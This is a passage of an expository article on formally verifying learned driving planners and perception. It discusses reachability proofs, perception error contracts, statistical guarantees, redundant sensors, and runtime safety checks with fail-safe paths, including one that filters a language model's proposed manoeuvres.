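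The proof is sound, but the situation it covers is easy. A car that simply held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind the front car after five seconds, more than the 52 metres it would need. The proof therefore mainly rules out gross errors by the network, such as speeding up. It also assumes that the front driver follows a script and never brakes harder than the script specifies.

Longer or less certain situations are harder to prove safe because the calculated bounds are slightly too wide at every step, and each step starts from the widened set. If each step made the set 10% too wide, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. In a 40-second spacecraft-docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA calculated grew so quickly that CORA could not prove anything. When the problem was balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers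 shrank the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original set.

Training can make proofs much easier. Sasaki and colleagues describe two networks that steer a small robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one whose training allowed for uncertainty about the robot's position.

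With a barrier certificate, a verifier doesn't have to follow the sets step by step. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the certificate as a function that is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe one, and that never rises as the system moves. Such a function gives an invariant, as the inequality $v^2/2b\le x_c-x$ does for the stopping controller. For learned controllers, another network can supply the function, which a verifier must then check over all states. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 12 problems of this kind, proving six certificates and refuting six. The systems had two to six state variables, whereas a junction with ten road users has 40 if each has a two-dimensional position and velocity.

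### When people respond differently

An aviation problem in the same comparison shows how much a verdict can depend on human behaviour. An aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. Every second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot how to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a permitted set. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA examined two kinds of pilot:

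| Initial descent | Pilot chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with the other, although both pilots follow the advice. An oncoming driver at a junction receives no advice and has many more options, so a proof about a learned planner would need limits on what that driver may do, like those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The calculated sets would also grow much faster with several drivers who may each brake, speed up or turn within those limits.

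### Rules over time, and what retraining changes

Many driving requirements concern a sequence of events, such as staying stopped until a school bus switches off its lights. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, which extends the notation used for traffic law to measured quantities and time limits. It also scores each drive against a rule. If a car must keep at least 2 metres from pedestrians, a drive that comes no closer than 2.5 metres scores +0.5, and one that gets as close as 1.4 metres scores −0.6.

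A regulator can calculate these scores without access to the network. In *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), a "regulator" wrote six rules for two learned controllers, one playing the video game *Mario Kart* and one driving a small robot. The regulator scored recorded runs, 100 of them in the game, and the designers used the results to adjust the training. After retraining, the share of runs that satisfied the rules rose by 43.8% on average, but the worst violation became milder for only three of the six rules.

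Sakano and colleagues call this verification, but it covers only the runs they recorded. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a run that breaks a rule but cannot prove that none exists.

Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one. A proof about a driving rule, by contrast, still holds after software updates. If the calculation takes minutes, as it did for the steering networks, engineers can rerun it for each version, but the result may differ. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks for the arterial road, using two sizes and eight random starting points, and none passed a stricter driving test.

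### Guarantees from samples

Statistics can offer a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large to verify or that a manufacturer keeps secret. If the probability of failure in one run is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^N$$

After 100 runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure $p$ is below about 3%. To show that $p$ is below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a failure. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, which makes the method attractive for large planners.

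It depends on later drives resembling the sample. Hu and colleagues point out that real driving data is incomplete and that its parts are not independent, so the usual statistical assumptions don't hold. A planner also affects its own sample, just as it affects its exposure.

Samari and colleagues describe two ways to draw firmer conclusions from data. One relies on a known limit on how fast the result can change. Suppose the closest distance to a pedestrian changes by at most half a metre for each 1 km/h of speed. Engineers can then test every whole speed from 0 to 50 km/h, and a margin of a quarter of a metre in each test covers all the speeds in between. This takes 51 tests for speed alone, but more than 17 billion for six quantities with 51 values each. The method also suits tactical decisions poorly, because a tiny change in input can change the whole outcome. If a planner waits when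 the gap is 6.99 seconds and goes when it is 7.01, no such limit exists at that point.

The other approach uses known structure. If a longer gap never made a turn more dangerous, engineers could test the shortest acceptable gap and be sure about all the longer ones. They can't assume that a trained network behaves so regularly. In the 2026 competition, the tools found a counterexample to each of the 50 monotonicity properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Such properties are difficult to prove, which is one reason many engineers prefer to supervise a learned planner while it drives.

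## Learned perception and what a proof must assume about it

Nearly every proof about a driving decision assumes that the scene is known accurately. RSS compares the true gap to the car ahead with a safe distance calculated from both cars' true speeds, and a proof about the left turn would depend on the oncoming car's true distance and speed. On the road, a trained network estimates these numbers from camera images, lidar points and radar echoes. If the estimates are wrong, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the actual scene.

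### Why "detects every pedestrian" is not a formula

To prove that a network $h$ detects every pedestrian, an engineer would have to write something like

$$\text{for every image } x:\quad \text{pedestrian}(x)\ \rightarrow\ h(x)=\text{yes}$$

Proving that a network detects pedestrians requires a mathematical statement of both the network's output and when an image shows a pedestrian. The output is easy to state because a trained network is a fixed formula. The other part needs a test on pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, and nobody has one. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers, and a man in a dark coat at dusk may share almost none of them with a child in a yellow raincoat. Engineers could use a second, better network as the test, but they would then prove only that the two networks agree, and both might miss the same wheelchair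 user.

Even a perfect test on pixels couldn't always determine whether a pedestrian is present, because a child hidden behind a parked van doesn't change the image. The requirement can therefore cover only pedestrians who are "visible enough", a term that also needs a definition.

Some researchers instead model how the street produces the image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, call the lack of a mathematical link between the two a central challenge. For an aircraft that lands by camera, they expressed a geometric model of the camera as a neural network, so that a verifier could examine the camera and the controller as one network. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that such a camera model has to be rebuilt for each new environment. Another group covered in the survey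 built artificial road scenes out of triangles and computed which car positions produce identical images. The largest scenes, which were far simpler than a wet city street full of people, had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suspect that vision "may be intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a car's safety. They are more hopeful about learned planning, where engineers can at least write down the properties to be verified.

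### Small changes to an image

Verifiers can prove a different property, called robustness, which most of the image problems in the 2026 verification competition tested. For a given image $x$, it requires that

$$\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \rightarrow\ h(x')=h(x)$$

Robustness here means that the network's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. That output may still be wrong, since a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image also meets this definition.

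The proof also covers only images within $\varepsilon$ of the ones engineers chose. Making $\varepsilon$ larger doesn't help much because, as Ghalan and colleagues note, a set wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that robustness around single images is no evidence that the whole system is robust. That seems right for detecting pedestrians in general, though robustness around single images is useful against sensor noise. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* describes how to bound the change in a perception network's output and pass that bound to the controller as a margin. The bound does not include any error the network makes on the undisturbed image.

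Much of the interest in robustness goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give a label of their choice, and they succeeded with every picture they tried. In one set of 64, the classifier labelled the altered pictures "ostrich", although the average change was barely visible, at less than 1% of the brightness range. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

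Random noise was far less harmful. When researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still identified about half correctly. Adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the space of possible images, so random sampling seldom finds them.

Serban and colleagues cited this result in their 2018 talk as a threat to tactical safety, and listed sensor wear and malicious attacks among the possible causes. Attacks are the more plausible cause, because an attacker can search for the pattern that fools the network, while a worn sensor is unlikely to produce it by chance. For ordinary driving, the result shows that a network can score well on test images and still fail badly on slightly altered versions of them. The problem persists after more than a decade of proposed defences and explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small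 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) takes it up again.

### Error bounds as a contract

Engineers can avoid pixels altogether by comparing the network's estimate with the truth. Nobody can define a lane marking by the colour of its pixels, Mitra and colleagues observe, but it is easy to say that a lane detector should report the car's distance from the lane's centre to within a certain error. Such a statement is a perception contract. If $s$ is the true state, $\hat s$ the estimate and $M(s)$ the set of estimates the contract allows, the argument has two halves:

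- **Conformance:** in every scene within the operational design domain (ODD), $\hat s$ lies in $M(s)$.
- **Correctness:** whenever $\hat s$ lies in $M(s)$, the planner keeps the car safe.

In the left-turn example, the planner needs a true gap of seven seconds. Suppose the contract allows the estimated distance to be up to 5% too long and the estimated speed up to 10% too low. The true gap could then be as small as $0.9/1.05$, or 86%, of the estimated one. The planner is therefore safe if it waits for an estimated gap of at least 8.2 seconds, which at 50 km/h is 113 metres instead of 97. This calculation proves the correctness half.

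A contract relates a network's estimate to the true state of the world, which is not part of the network's input. Contracts "cannot hence be formally verified", as Mitra and colleagues put it. Engineers can only check whether a network conforms to its contract on data for which they know the true state.

A contract's error limit can vary with conditions, allowing larger errors at long range or in poor light. A single limit loose enough for fog would make the car far too cautious in sunshine. Engineers can also use contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe, by starting with a wide range and removing those where the safety argument fails. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied a method of this kind to an aircraft landing by camera and found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe.

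While driving, the car has only the estimate, so the contract must work in reverse, from the estimate to the possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed learning a map from each perceived value to its likely error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a related idea on a simulated car that followed another car and kept to its lane. They trained a network to turn each estimate into a set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acted as if the most dangerous state in the set were true. If the gap estimated from the camera is 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 34, the controller acts as if the gap were 22.

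They proved that the car stays safe as long as the set always contains the true state. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations of road, weather and steering controller were indeed safe. With the learned detectors, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 combinations with fog and rain, even though its braking used the RSS formula. The correction rescued 33 of them:

| Steering controller | Unsafe in fog and rain, uncorrected | Unsafe in fog and rain, corrected |
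|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Stanley | 15 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Kinematic | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The corrected cars were not especially timid. In the 33 rescued runs they took on average 2.8% longer than cars with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses occurred at random, only about one in 10,000 sequences of 100 readings would have none. Most misses evidently did no harm, since otherwise the correction would have prevented almost no failures.

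All three controllers had the same detectors, roads and weather, yet one never failed. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps that controller kept the car in positions where the estimates were better, or left more room for error. It would be unwise to assume that a contract validated with one planner protects another.

### Abstractions fitted to data

A contract specifies which estimates are allowed but not how often each error occurs. To include error rates, engineers can represent the network with a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true situation, the share of test images for which the network gave each answer. A program can then combine the table with models of the planner and the car's motion to calculate the probability of a crash. Mitra and colleagues describe applications to an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway and to a car approaching a pedestrian. In the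 pedestrian work, the researchers used different error rates for different distances because detectors do worse far away.

The result depends on how errors are related from one reading to the next. Suppose a car takes five readings of a pedestrian before it must brake, and the network misses one pedestrian in ten on each reading. If the errors are independent, it misses one pedestrian in 100,000 on all five readings. Now suppose that 1% of pedestrians wear something the network never recognises, and that it misses the others slightly less often, which keeps the average at one in ten. It then misses about one pedestrian in 100 on all five readings. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, but a pedestrian is about a thousand times more likely to be missed on all five readings in the second. Mitra and colleagues note that many current methods treat each reading separately, and they list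 sequences of readings as future work.

A later version of the taxiway study used no probabilities. Its model allowed the network to give any answer, and a tool worked out which sequences of answers would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. This gives the developers a precise requirement that they can use in training or check while the aircraft is moving, but it doesn't show that the network meets that requirement.

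Other researchers have modelled the camera instead. They trained a generator, a network that turns a position into a plausible image, and connected it to the controller. The combined network has only a few inputs, such as the aircraft's position and heading, so existing verifiers can handle it. The guarantee applies only to images the generator can produce, so they also measured how much of the range of plausible images the generator covered.

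### Guarantees with a probability attached

Conformal prediction gives a limit on a network's error without a model of the network. Engineers run the network on scenes where they know the truth and sort the errors by size. With 99 such scenes, they take the 95th smallest error. If it is three metres, the error in the next scene will be at most three metres with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new scene comes from the same source as the old ones.

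This is a theorem that applies to networks of any size, but the probabilities it guarantees are modest. Mitra and colleagues report a simulated racing car with noisy lidar for which the method could guarantee 75% safety. To guarantee a limit that fails only once in a million scenes, engineers would need at least 999,999 scenes with known truth, and the limit would be the largest error among them. That limit might well be too large for a planner to use.

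Collecting ground truth is expensive. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...* that, even on favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images to show by direct testing that camera perception causes far fewer deaths than human drivers do. Labelling them by hand would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

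### Two sensors and the independence assumption

Redundant sensors could reduce these numbers if their misses were independent. Suppose a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 scenes, and the car brakes if either one detects something. As with two planners of different designs, both fail together once in 100 million scenes if their misses are independent, but once in 100,000 if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause. Testing each channel on about 30,000 scenes would be enough to support the figure of 100 million if the misses were known to be independent, but channels whose misses shared causes would pass the same tests.

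In general, if each channel misses with probability $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximation

$$p_{\text{both}}\approx \rho\,p+p^2$$

For $p$ = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Correlation | Both channels miss once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million scenes |
| 0.0001 | 50 million scenes |
| 0.01 | about 1 million scenes |
| 0.1 | about 100,000 scenes |
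| 0.6 | about 17,000 scenes |

The last row is realistic for some pairs of networks. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks in a pair learned from the same data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using a different network structure had almost no effect. This fits a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on different data.

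Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to simulate different sensors, helped more, but not nearly enough to justify multiplying their error rates.

These were toy images, and the researchers say the results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Physically different sensors should share fewer errors. Mud on a lens doesn't affect radar, and a metal plate in the road that confuses radar may not affect a camera. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), which gives an industry view, uses these examples to argue for two channels that can each drive the car alone. It warns that sensors whose data flow into a single model of the scene may be redundant without being independent. An end-to-end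 network that takes in all the sensor data at once has this weakness, so engineers would have to test it as one system.

Engineers who claim that the two channels fail independently must also demonstrate it. To get close to one joint miss in 100 million scenes, they must show that the correlation between the channels' misses is no more than about 0.0001. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes hundreds of millions of scenes, roughly as many as testing the two channels together. Redundancy then does little to reduce the testing needed, unless engineers can rule out shared causes by physical argument. If either channel can trigger braking, the car also reacts to the false alarms of both, and unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

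### Fog, hidden people and unfamiliar objects

Three common difficulties affect the substitutes in different ways:

| | Fog | Person hidden behind a van | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error contract | Holds only if its limits allow for fog | There is no estimate to limit | Nobody has checked the limits for it |
| Fitted abstraction | Needs separate error rates | Counts as a miss only if the test data record hidden people | Has no entry in the table |
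| Probabilistic guarantee | Can fail in every foggy scene and still hold on average | Covers such cases only on average | New scenes no longer resemble the old ones |
| Redundant sensors | Camera and lidar get worse together, radar much less | All the sensors may miss the person | Networks may share the gap in their training |

Fog is the most manageable of the three, because engineers can reproduce it and measure its effect. But a guarantee that holds on average may not hold in fog. If 4% of calibration scenes are foggy, a 95% guarantee permits the network to exceed its error limit in every one of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how fog reduces a camera's contrast and a lidar's range but has little effect on radar. Water or dirt on a radar's cover can impair it, though, and echoes can produce ghost objects. Spray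 on a dirty motorway may impair all three sensors.

Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies had paid little attention to such combinations. They published a toolkit with 94 ways to corrupt recorded sensor data, including combined faults. Engineers can use it to measure how well a perception system performs when several sensors deteriorate at once. It does not measure how often this happens on real roads, which determines the correlation.

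Better recognition doesn't help with the hidden pedestrian. The assumption has to be made in the driving rule rather than in perception, and the rule must limit the car's speed past the vans whatever the sensors detect.

Sensors that measure shape have an advantage with unfamiliar objects. Lidar can register something solid in the lane even if no network can identify it, which may be enough for braking but not for predicting what the object will do next. Mitra and colleagues suggest combining fitted abstractions with detectors that flag scenes unlike the training data, since the guarantees are valid only within a narrow ODD. They also describe monitors that predict whether a system is about to leave its ODD, using only quantities the system can measure while driving. Thick fog is a fairly easy case for such a monitor, but an overturned trailer that the network labels as open road with high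 confidence is much harder.

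## Proven checks placed around a learned planner

Engineers can get a guarantee without verifying a learned planner if a second program checks its proposals and can overrule them. The second program must be simple enough to verify. It doesn't have to drive well, because the learned planner does most of the driving.

### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers call the standard form of this idea Simplex. An advanced controller, here the learned planner, is meant to drive comfortably and make progress as well as avoid crashes. A baseline controller follows simple rules that keep the car safe. A decision module monitors the car and switches between the two controllers.

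The module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still handle the situation. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, worked out when to switch for a car that must stop at a particular point on the shoulder. Their baseline controller uses goal-aware RSS, an extension of RSS whose rules must also bring the car to a goal. On the last stretch, the controller keeps the car's speed constant for a while and then brakes gently, so it can take over only if the car still has room to stop that gently.

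The researchers found the switching rule while trying to complete the proof. The planner may keep control only if the car would still have enough room to stop after two more cycles of full acceleration. The check must cover two cycles because a switch takes effect only at the end of the current cycle. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, brakes at 4 m/s², can accelerate at 3 m/s² and makes ten decisions a second. It needs 24 metres to stop, and the decision module takes control away from the planner when fewer than 29 metres remain.

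The proof assumes that the other cars hold a constant speed and that perception makes no errors. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin for perception errors.

### A planner that may request anything

Selvaraj and colleagues' theorem about the stopping controller also holds for any request within the planner's limits, even if a random number generator produces the requests.

Their first safety controller assumes that the planner will accelerate as hard as it can until the next decision. A later version uses the acceleration the planner has actually requested, which lets the planner keep control for longer. Take a car at 100 km/h that accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at up to 8 m/s², with a new decision every half-second. The first version intervenes 68 metres from the stopping point. The later version intervenes at 62 metres if the requested acceleration is zero, and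 at 57 metres if the request is to brake at 3 m/s². Selvaraj and colleagues used their prover to show that the later version never needs a longer distance than the first, whatever the car's speed and its acceleration and braking limits.

The later version was harder to get right, because the obvious formula for stopping distance can accept a request that takes the car over the line. Suppose a car is rolling at 2 m/s, 60 centimetres from a stop line. It makes one decision a second, and the planner requests braking at 3 m/s². The formula adds the distance covered in that second to the braking distance afterwards and gives 56 centimetres, so the controller accepts the request. But the car stops after two-thirds of a second, having rolled 67 centimetres, which puts it 7 centimetres past the line. The formula's result is too low because it treats the car as driving backwards for the last third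 of the second.

Selvaraj and colleagues fixed this with a separate case for cars that stop early. They also point out that a small change to the model would have made the wrong formula provable. If the guarantee had to hold only at the end of each full period, the proof would not cover the moment when the car crosses the line.

The theorem applies only if perception reports an obstacle while the car still has room to stop. It does not cover the pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, because braking at 8 m/s² takes 12.1 metres even without any delay. Covering this case would require another component to work out where people might step out before anyone appears.

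### One cycle of a check in traffic

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment, within stated limits on how they move. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes using these sets to check an automated car's plans while it is driving, and reports a test on a real car. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) describes a full cycle built around this check.

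The left turn on the way to the hospital illustrates this. The car is moving at 18 km/h, ten metres short of the oncoming lane. The planner proposes to cross the lane without stopping and enter the side street, based on its prediction of what other people will do.

The check then calculates what they could do without breaking traffic rules. The oncoming car is 97 metres away and travelling at the 50 km/h speed limit. If it brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and doesn't speed, it will cover 10 to 14 metres in one second and 12 to 42 metres in three. After five seconds, when the turning car has cleared the lane, the oncoming car will still be at least 27 metres away. But the pedestrian near the side street could step onto the crossing at any time, so the pedestrian's reachable set overlaps the proposed path.

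The check next finds the last point on the path from which the car can still reach safety. The car has to stop before the oncoming lane, because stopping just before the crossing would leave it standing in that lane. Stopping takes 4.6 metres with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s². The car can therefore follow the planner's path for just over a second before it must brake.

The software calculates a fail-safe path from that point to a standstill and stores it. The car may then follow the first second of the planner's path, because it has a safe way to stop afterward. A fraction of a second later, the planner proposes a new path and the cycle repeats. If the pedestrian has walked away, the check may approve the whole turn. If it can't approve anything new, the car carries out the stored stop.

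*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply both a planned path and a fail-safe path. A verifier checks the fail-safe path against the worst-case positions of other road users.

### Why there must always be a fallback

The proof that the cycle works uses induction. The car starts at a standstill, and its fail-safe path is to stay there. In every later cycle, it either receives a new verified path, which ends in a new fail-safe path, or continues along its existing fail-safe path. It therefore always has a safe path to follow.

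The old path is still safe after the traffic has moved, because the earlier reachable sets contained every legal movement of the road users the car had seen. They did not cover anyone still hidden, so a cyclist who appears from behind a hedge could ride into the stored path. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) therefore extends the approach to hidden areas and limited sensor range. On the street with the parked vans, such a check would have to allow for someone walking out of each gap.

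The fail-safe path must also end in a state from which the car can continue indefinitely without a collision, which Pek and Althoff call "invariably safe". Avoiding every collision for five seconds is not enough if the car is then heading for a wall at 50 km/h. Finding every invariably safe state would take too long, so they use two groups that are easy to recognise: states where the car can stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes fully, and states where it can swerve into a free neighbouring lane.

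With the limits from the tests, a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle needs about 28 metres to stop but only 17 metres to swerve. The planner can therefore keep control for longer when there is a free lane to swerve into.

### Tests with a hostile planner

An earlier study, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), aimed for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident however others behave within traffic rules. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. The tests were simulations built from drives in Munich, according to *The accident preventers* (2020), a press release from the Technical University of Munich. To save time, the software used simplified models that let road users reach more places than they really could, which makes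 the check more cautious but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Pek and Althoff then carried out 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. For some, they wrote a malicious planner that chose speeds at random and steered from side to side. In one test, this planner accelerated the BMW towards a foam car at about 36 km/h, and the fail-safe path stopped the BMW directly in front of it. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in every experiment. In the three tests they describe in detail, each check took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

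These tests involved few road users. To see how often the check would intervene in dense traffic, the researchers recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the check on the recordings afterwards. Of four drives, they analysed the one with the most interventions. The check rejected 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64%, for these reasons:

| Reason for the rejection | Justified? | Number |
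|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | Yes | 26 |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | Yes | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | Yes | 3 |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | No | 33 |
| Software failed to find an existing fail-safe path | No | 14 |
| Another car left the mapped area | No | 7 |

More than half of the rejections were unjustified. Pek and Althoff argue that passengers would hardly have noticed, since the longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by only 30%. This is plausible, but the BMW never slowed down, so the study couldn't show how drivers behind would have reacted. A learned planner might also trigger the check more or less often than this driver did.

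### Reducing unnecessary interventions

Adding the missing right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of false alarms. In one case, the BMW was turning right while an oncoming vehicle could turn left into the same street. A check that accounted for the BMW's priority could ignore that possibility, but its guarantee would then depend on the other driver giving way. Making a check less cautious often means adding an assumption like this.

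*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* notes that gentler fail-safe braking makes overcautious driving more likely, and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 3.5 seconds at that rate, but takes 6.9 seconds at 2 m/s². During the extra time, other road users' reachable sets keep growing, so more of the planner's proposals fail the check.

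More computation can reduce false alarms without adding assumptions. The software in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) refines its sets of positions in rounds, and each round removes some that the car couldn't reach. The researchers chose to run as many rounds as possible and accepted that the software would occasionally miss a deadline. In Pek and Althoff's cycle, the car could respond to a missed deadline by continuing along its stored path.

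### Training with the check in place

Reinforcement learning needs a check even more, because the network learns by trying actions that may be bad. In provably safe reinforcement learning, a verified check limits the network's actions during and after training. The check can remove unsafe actions before the network chooses, as Hoel and colleagues' hand-made restriction did on simulated highways. It can also replace an unsafe choice with a fallback or change it to the nearest safe action. For example, if the network chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s² but the safe limit is 0.5 m/s², the check reduces the acceleration to 0.5 m/s².

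Selvaraj and colleagues, who used the prover KeYmaera X, mention that Fulton and Platzer protected learned controllers by combining proofs in the same prover with monitoring during operation. The guarantee covers every action the car carries out, including the first ones in training, as long as the assumptions hold.

A proven check doesn't mean that the network has learned to drive safely. Suppose the network keeps proposing to pull out in front of lorries, and the check makes the car wait each time. If training rewards the network for the outcome of waiting, it may learn to keep proposing to pull out. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the check intervenes, which should encourage better proposals. But a network that has never been trained on the consequences of its unsafe choices may still depend on the check, so removing the check after training would remove the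 guarantee.

### Checking a language model

Some researchers now let large language models, the technology behind chatbots, choose manoeuvres. These models can reason about unusual scenes, but they sometimes produce false information and account poorly for how a car moves. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) combines a language model with a reachability check.

Their software describes the traffic in words, and the model returns up to three manoeuvres in order of preference, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". The software turns each manoeuvre into a formula in temporal logic. It then calculates the set of positions the car could occupy at each moment if it obeyed the formula and avoided everyone else. If that set becomes empty, the manoeuvre would lead to a collision and the software tries the next one.

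In one example, the car was approaching a junction in a German town, and the researchers added the instruction "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o, the language model they used, first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The set for this manoeuvre became empty after 2.4 seconds because of a vehicle ahead, so the manoeuvre failed the check. Moving right at a steady speed also failed, but slowing down in the same lane passed.

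The software then added three traffic rules to the check, and slowing down failed the check too. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which one of the rules forbids unless there is a reason. With no approved manoeuvre left, the car switched to its fail-safe path and stopped.

In tests on 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the three suggestions passed in 99.8% of cases on average, and the first suggestion passed in about 90%. These tests used the paths that other vehicles took in the recordings and left out the traffic rules, so they were easier to pass than a check against everything those vehicles might do. Telling the language model about the rules made safe suggestions only slightly more common, so Lin and colleagues put the rules in the check instead.

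A manoeuvre can pass SanDRA's check even if no drivable path exists. The check requires that the set of positions the car can reach never becomes empty, but SanDRA calculates this set with a simplified model of the car and makes it slightly too large, so it can include positions the real car cannot reach. Overestimating where other road users could be adds caution. The strict guarantee comes from the fail-safe path, which the software calculates in parallel. The car also uses that path if the language model answers too late or its connection fails.

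### Whether the planner is proven safe

The proof shows that the combination of planner, check and fallback is safe, however bad the planner is, so it doesn't show that the learned planner itself is safe. Pek and Althoff's malicious planner, for example, was as dangerous after 127 successful experiments as before them.

A passenger may reasonably say this doesn't matter, since the combination drives the car. The guarantee also has a practical advantage over a direct proof about the network, because engineers can retrain the planner every week without repeating the proof, as long as the check, the fallback and the components these depend on stay the same.

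But the combination is safe only under assumptions about perception, braking and other people. Pek and Althoff say that if a collision still happens, they can show that someone else broke a traffic rule. That follows only if the car detected everyone and performed as its model predicted. In their tests, they assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. A child can run faster than that, so the car could hit one even though no one else had broken a rule. Their assumption about braking was safer, because the fail-safe paths needed only 4 m/s² of deceleration, which many cars can manage even on a wet road.

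The planner's quality matters because it determines how often safety depends on these assumptions. Suppose a planner needs the check to prevent a crash once in 1,000 kilometres, and an assumption is false on one in 1,000 of those occasions. If the two events are unrelated, the planner and check together fail once in a million kilometres. With a planner that needs the check every kilometre, they would fail once in 1,000 kilometres, even though the theorem is the same.

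Failures of the planner and the check may well be related. If fog hides a pedestrian from the planner, it also hides the pedestrian from a check that uses the same sensors. Pek and Althoff's check also intervenes at the last possible moment, which avoids unnecessary braking but leaves little room for error. So a maker still needs evidence about how well the planner drives.

### Unfamiliar situations and dangerous stops

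A check has an advantage when the car meets something unlike the network's training data. The network may propose something bizarre, but the check tests every proposal against the same physics. The seven false alarms about a car leaving the mapped area were fairly harmless mistakes. The software couldn't match that car to a road, so it assumed the car might drive anywhere.

The check is less useful if perception misses the unfamiliar object, or if the check doesn't cover the danger. When a Waymo car drove into floodwater in April 2026, there was no other road user to avoid. A collision check would have approved the path unless its engineers had defined deep water as an obstacle. A check without a rule about school buses would let a car pass one when the road ahead was clear.

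Stopping can also be the wrong fallback. A car standing in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in greater danger than a moving one, and robotaxis that stopped in confusing situations have blocked fire engines. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planner ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because those drivers have a duty to keep their distance. If the car brakes hard and a van hits it from behind, the guarantee still holds, since the van's driver was responsible.

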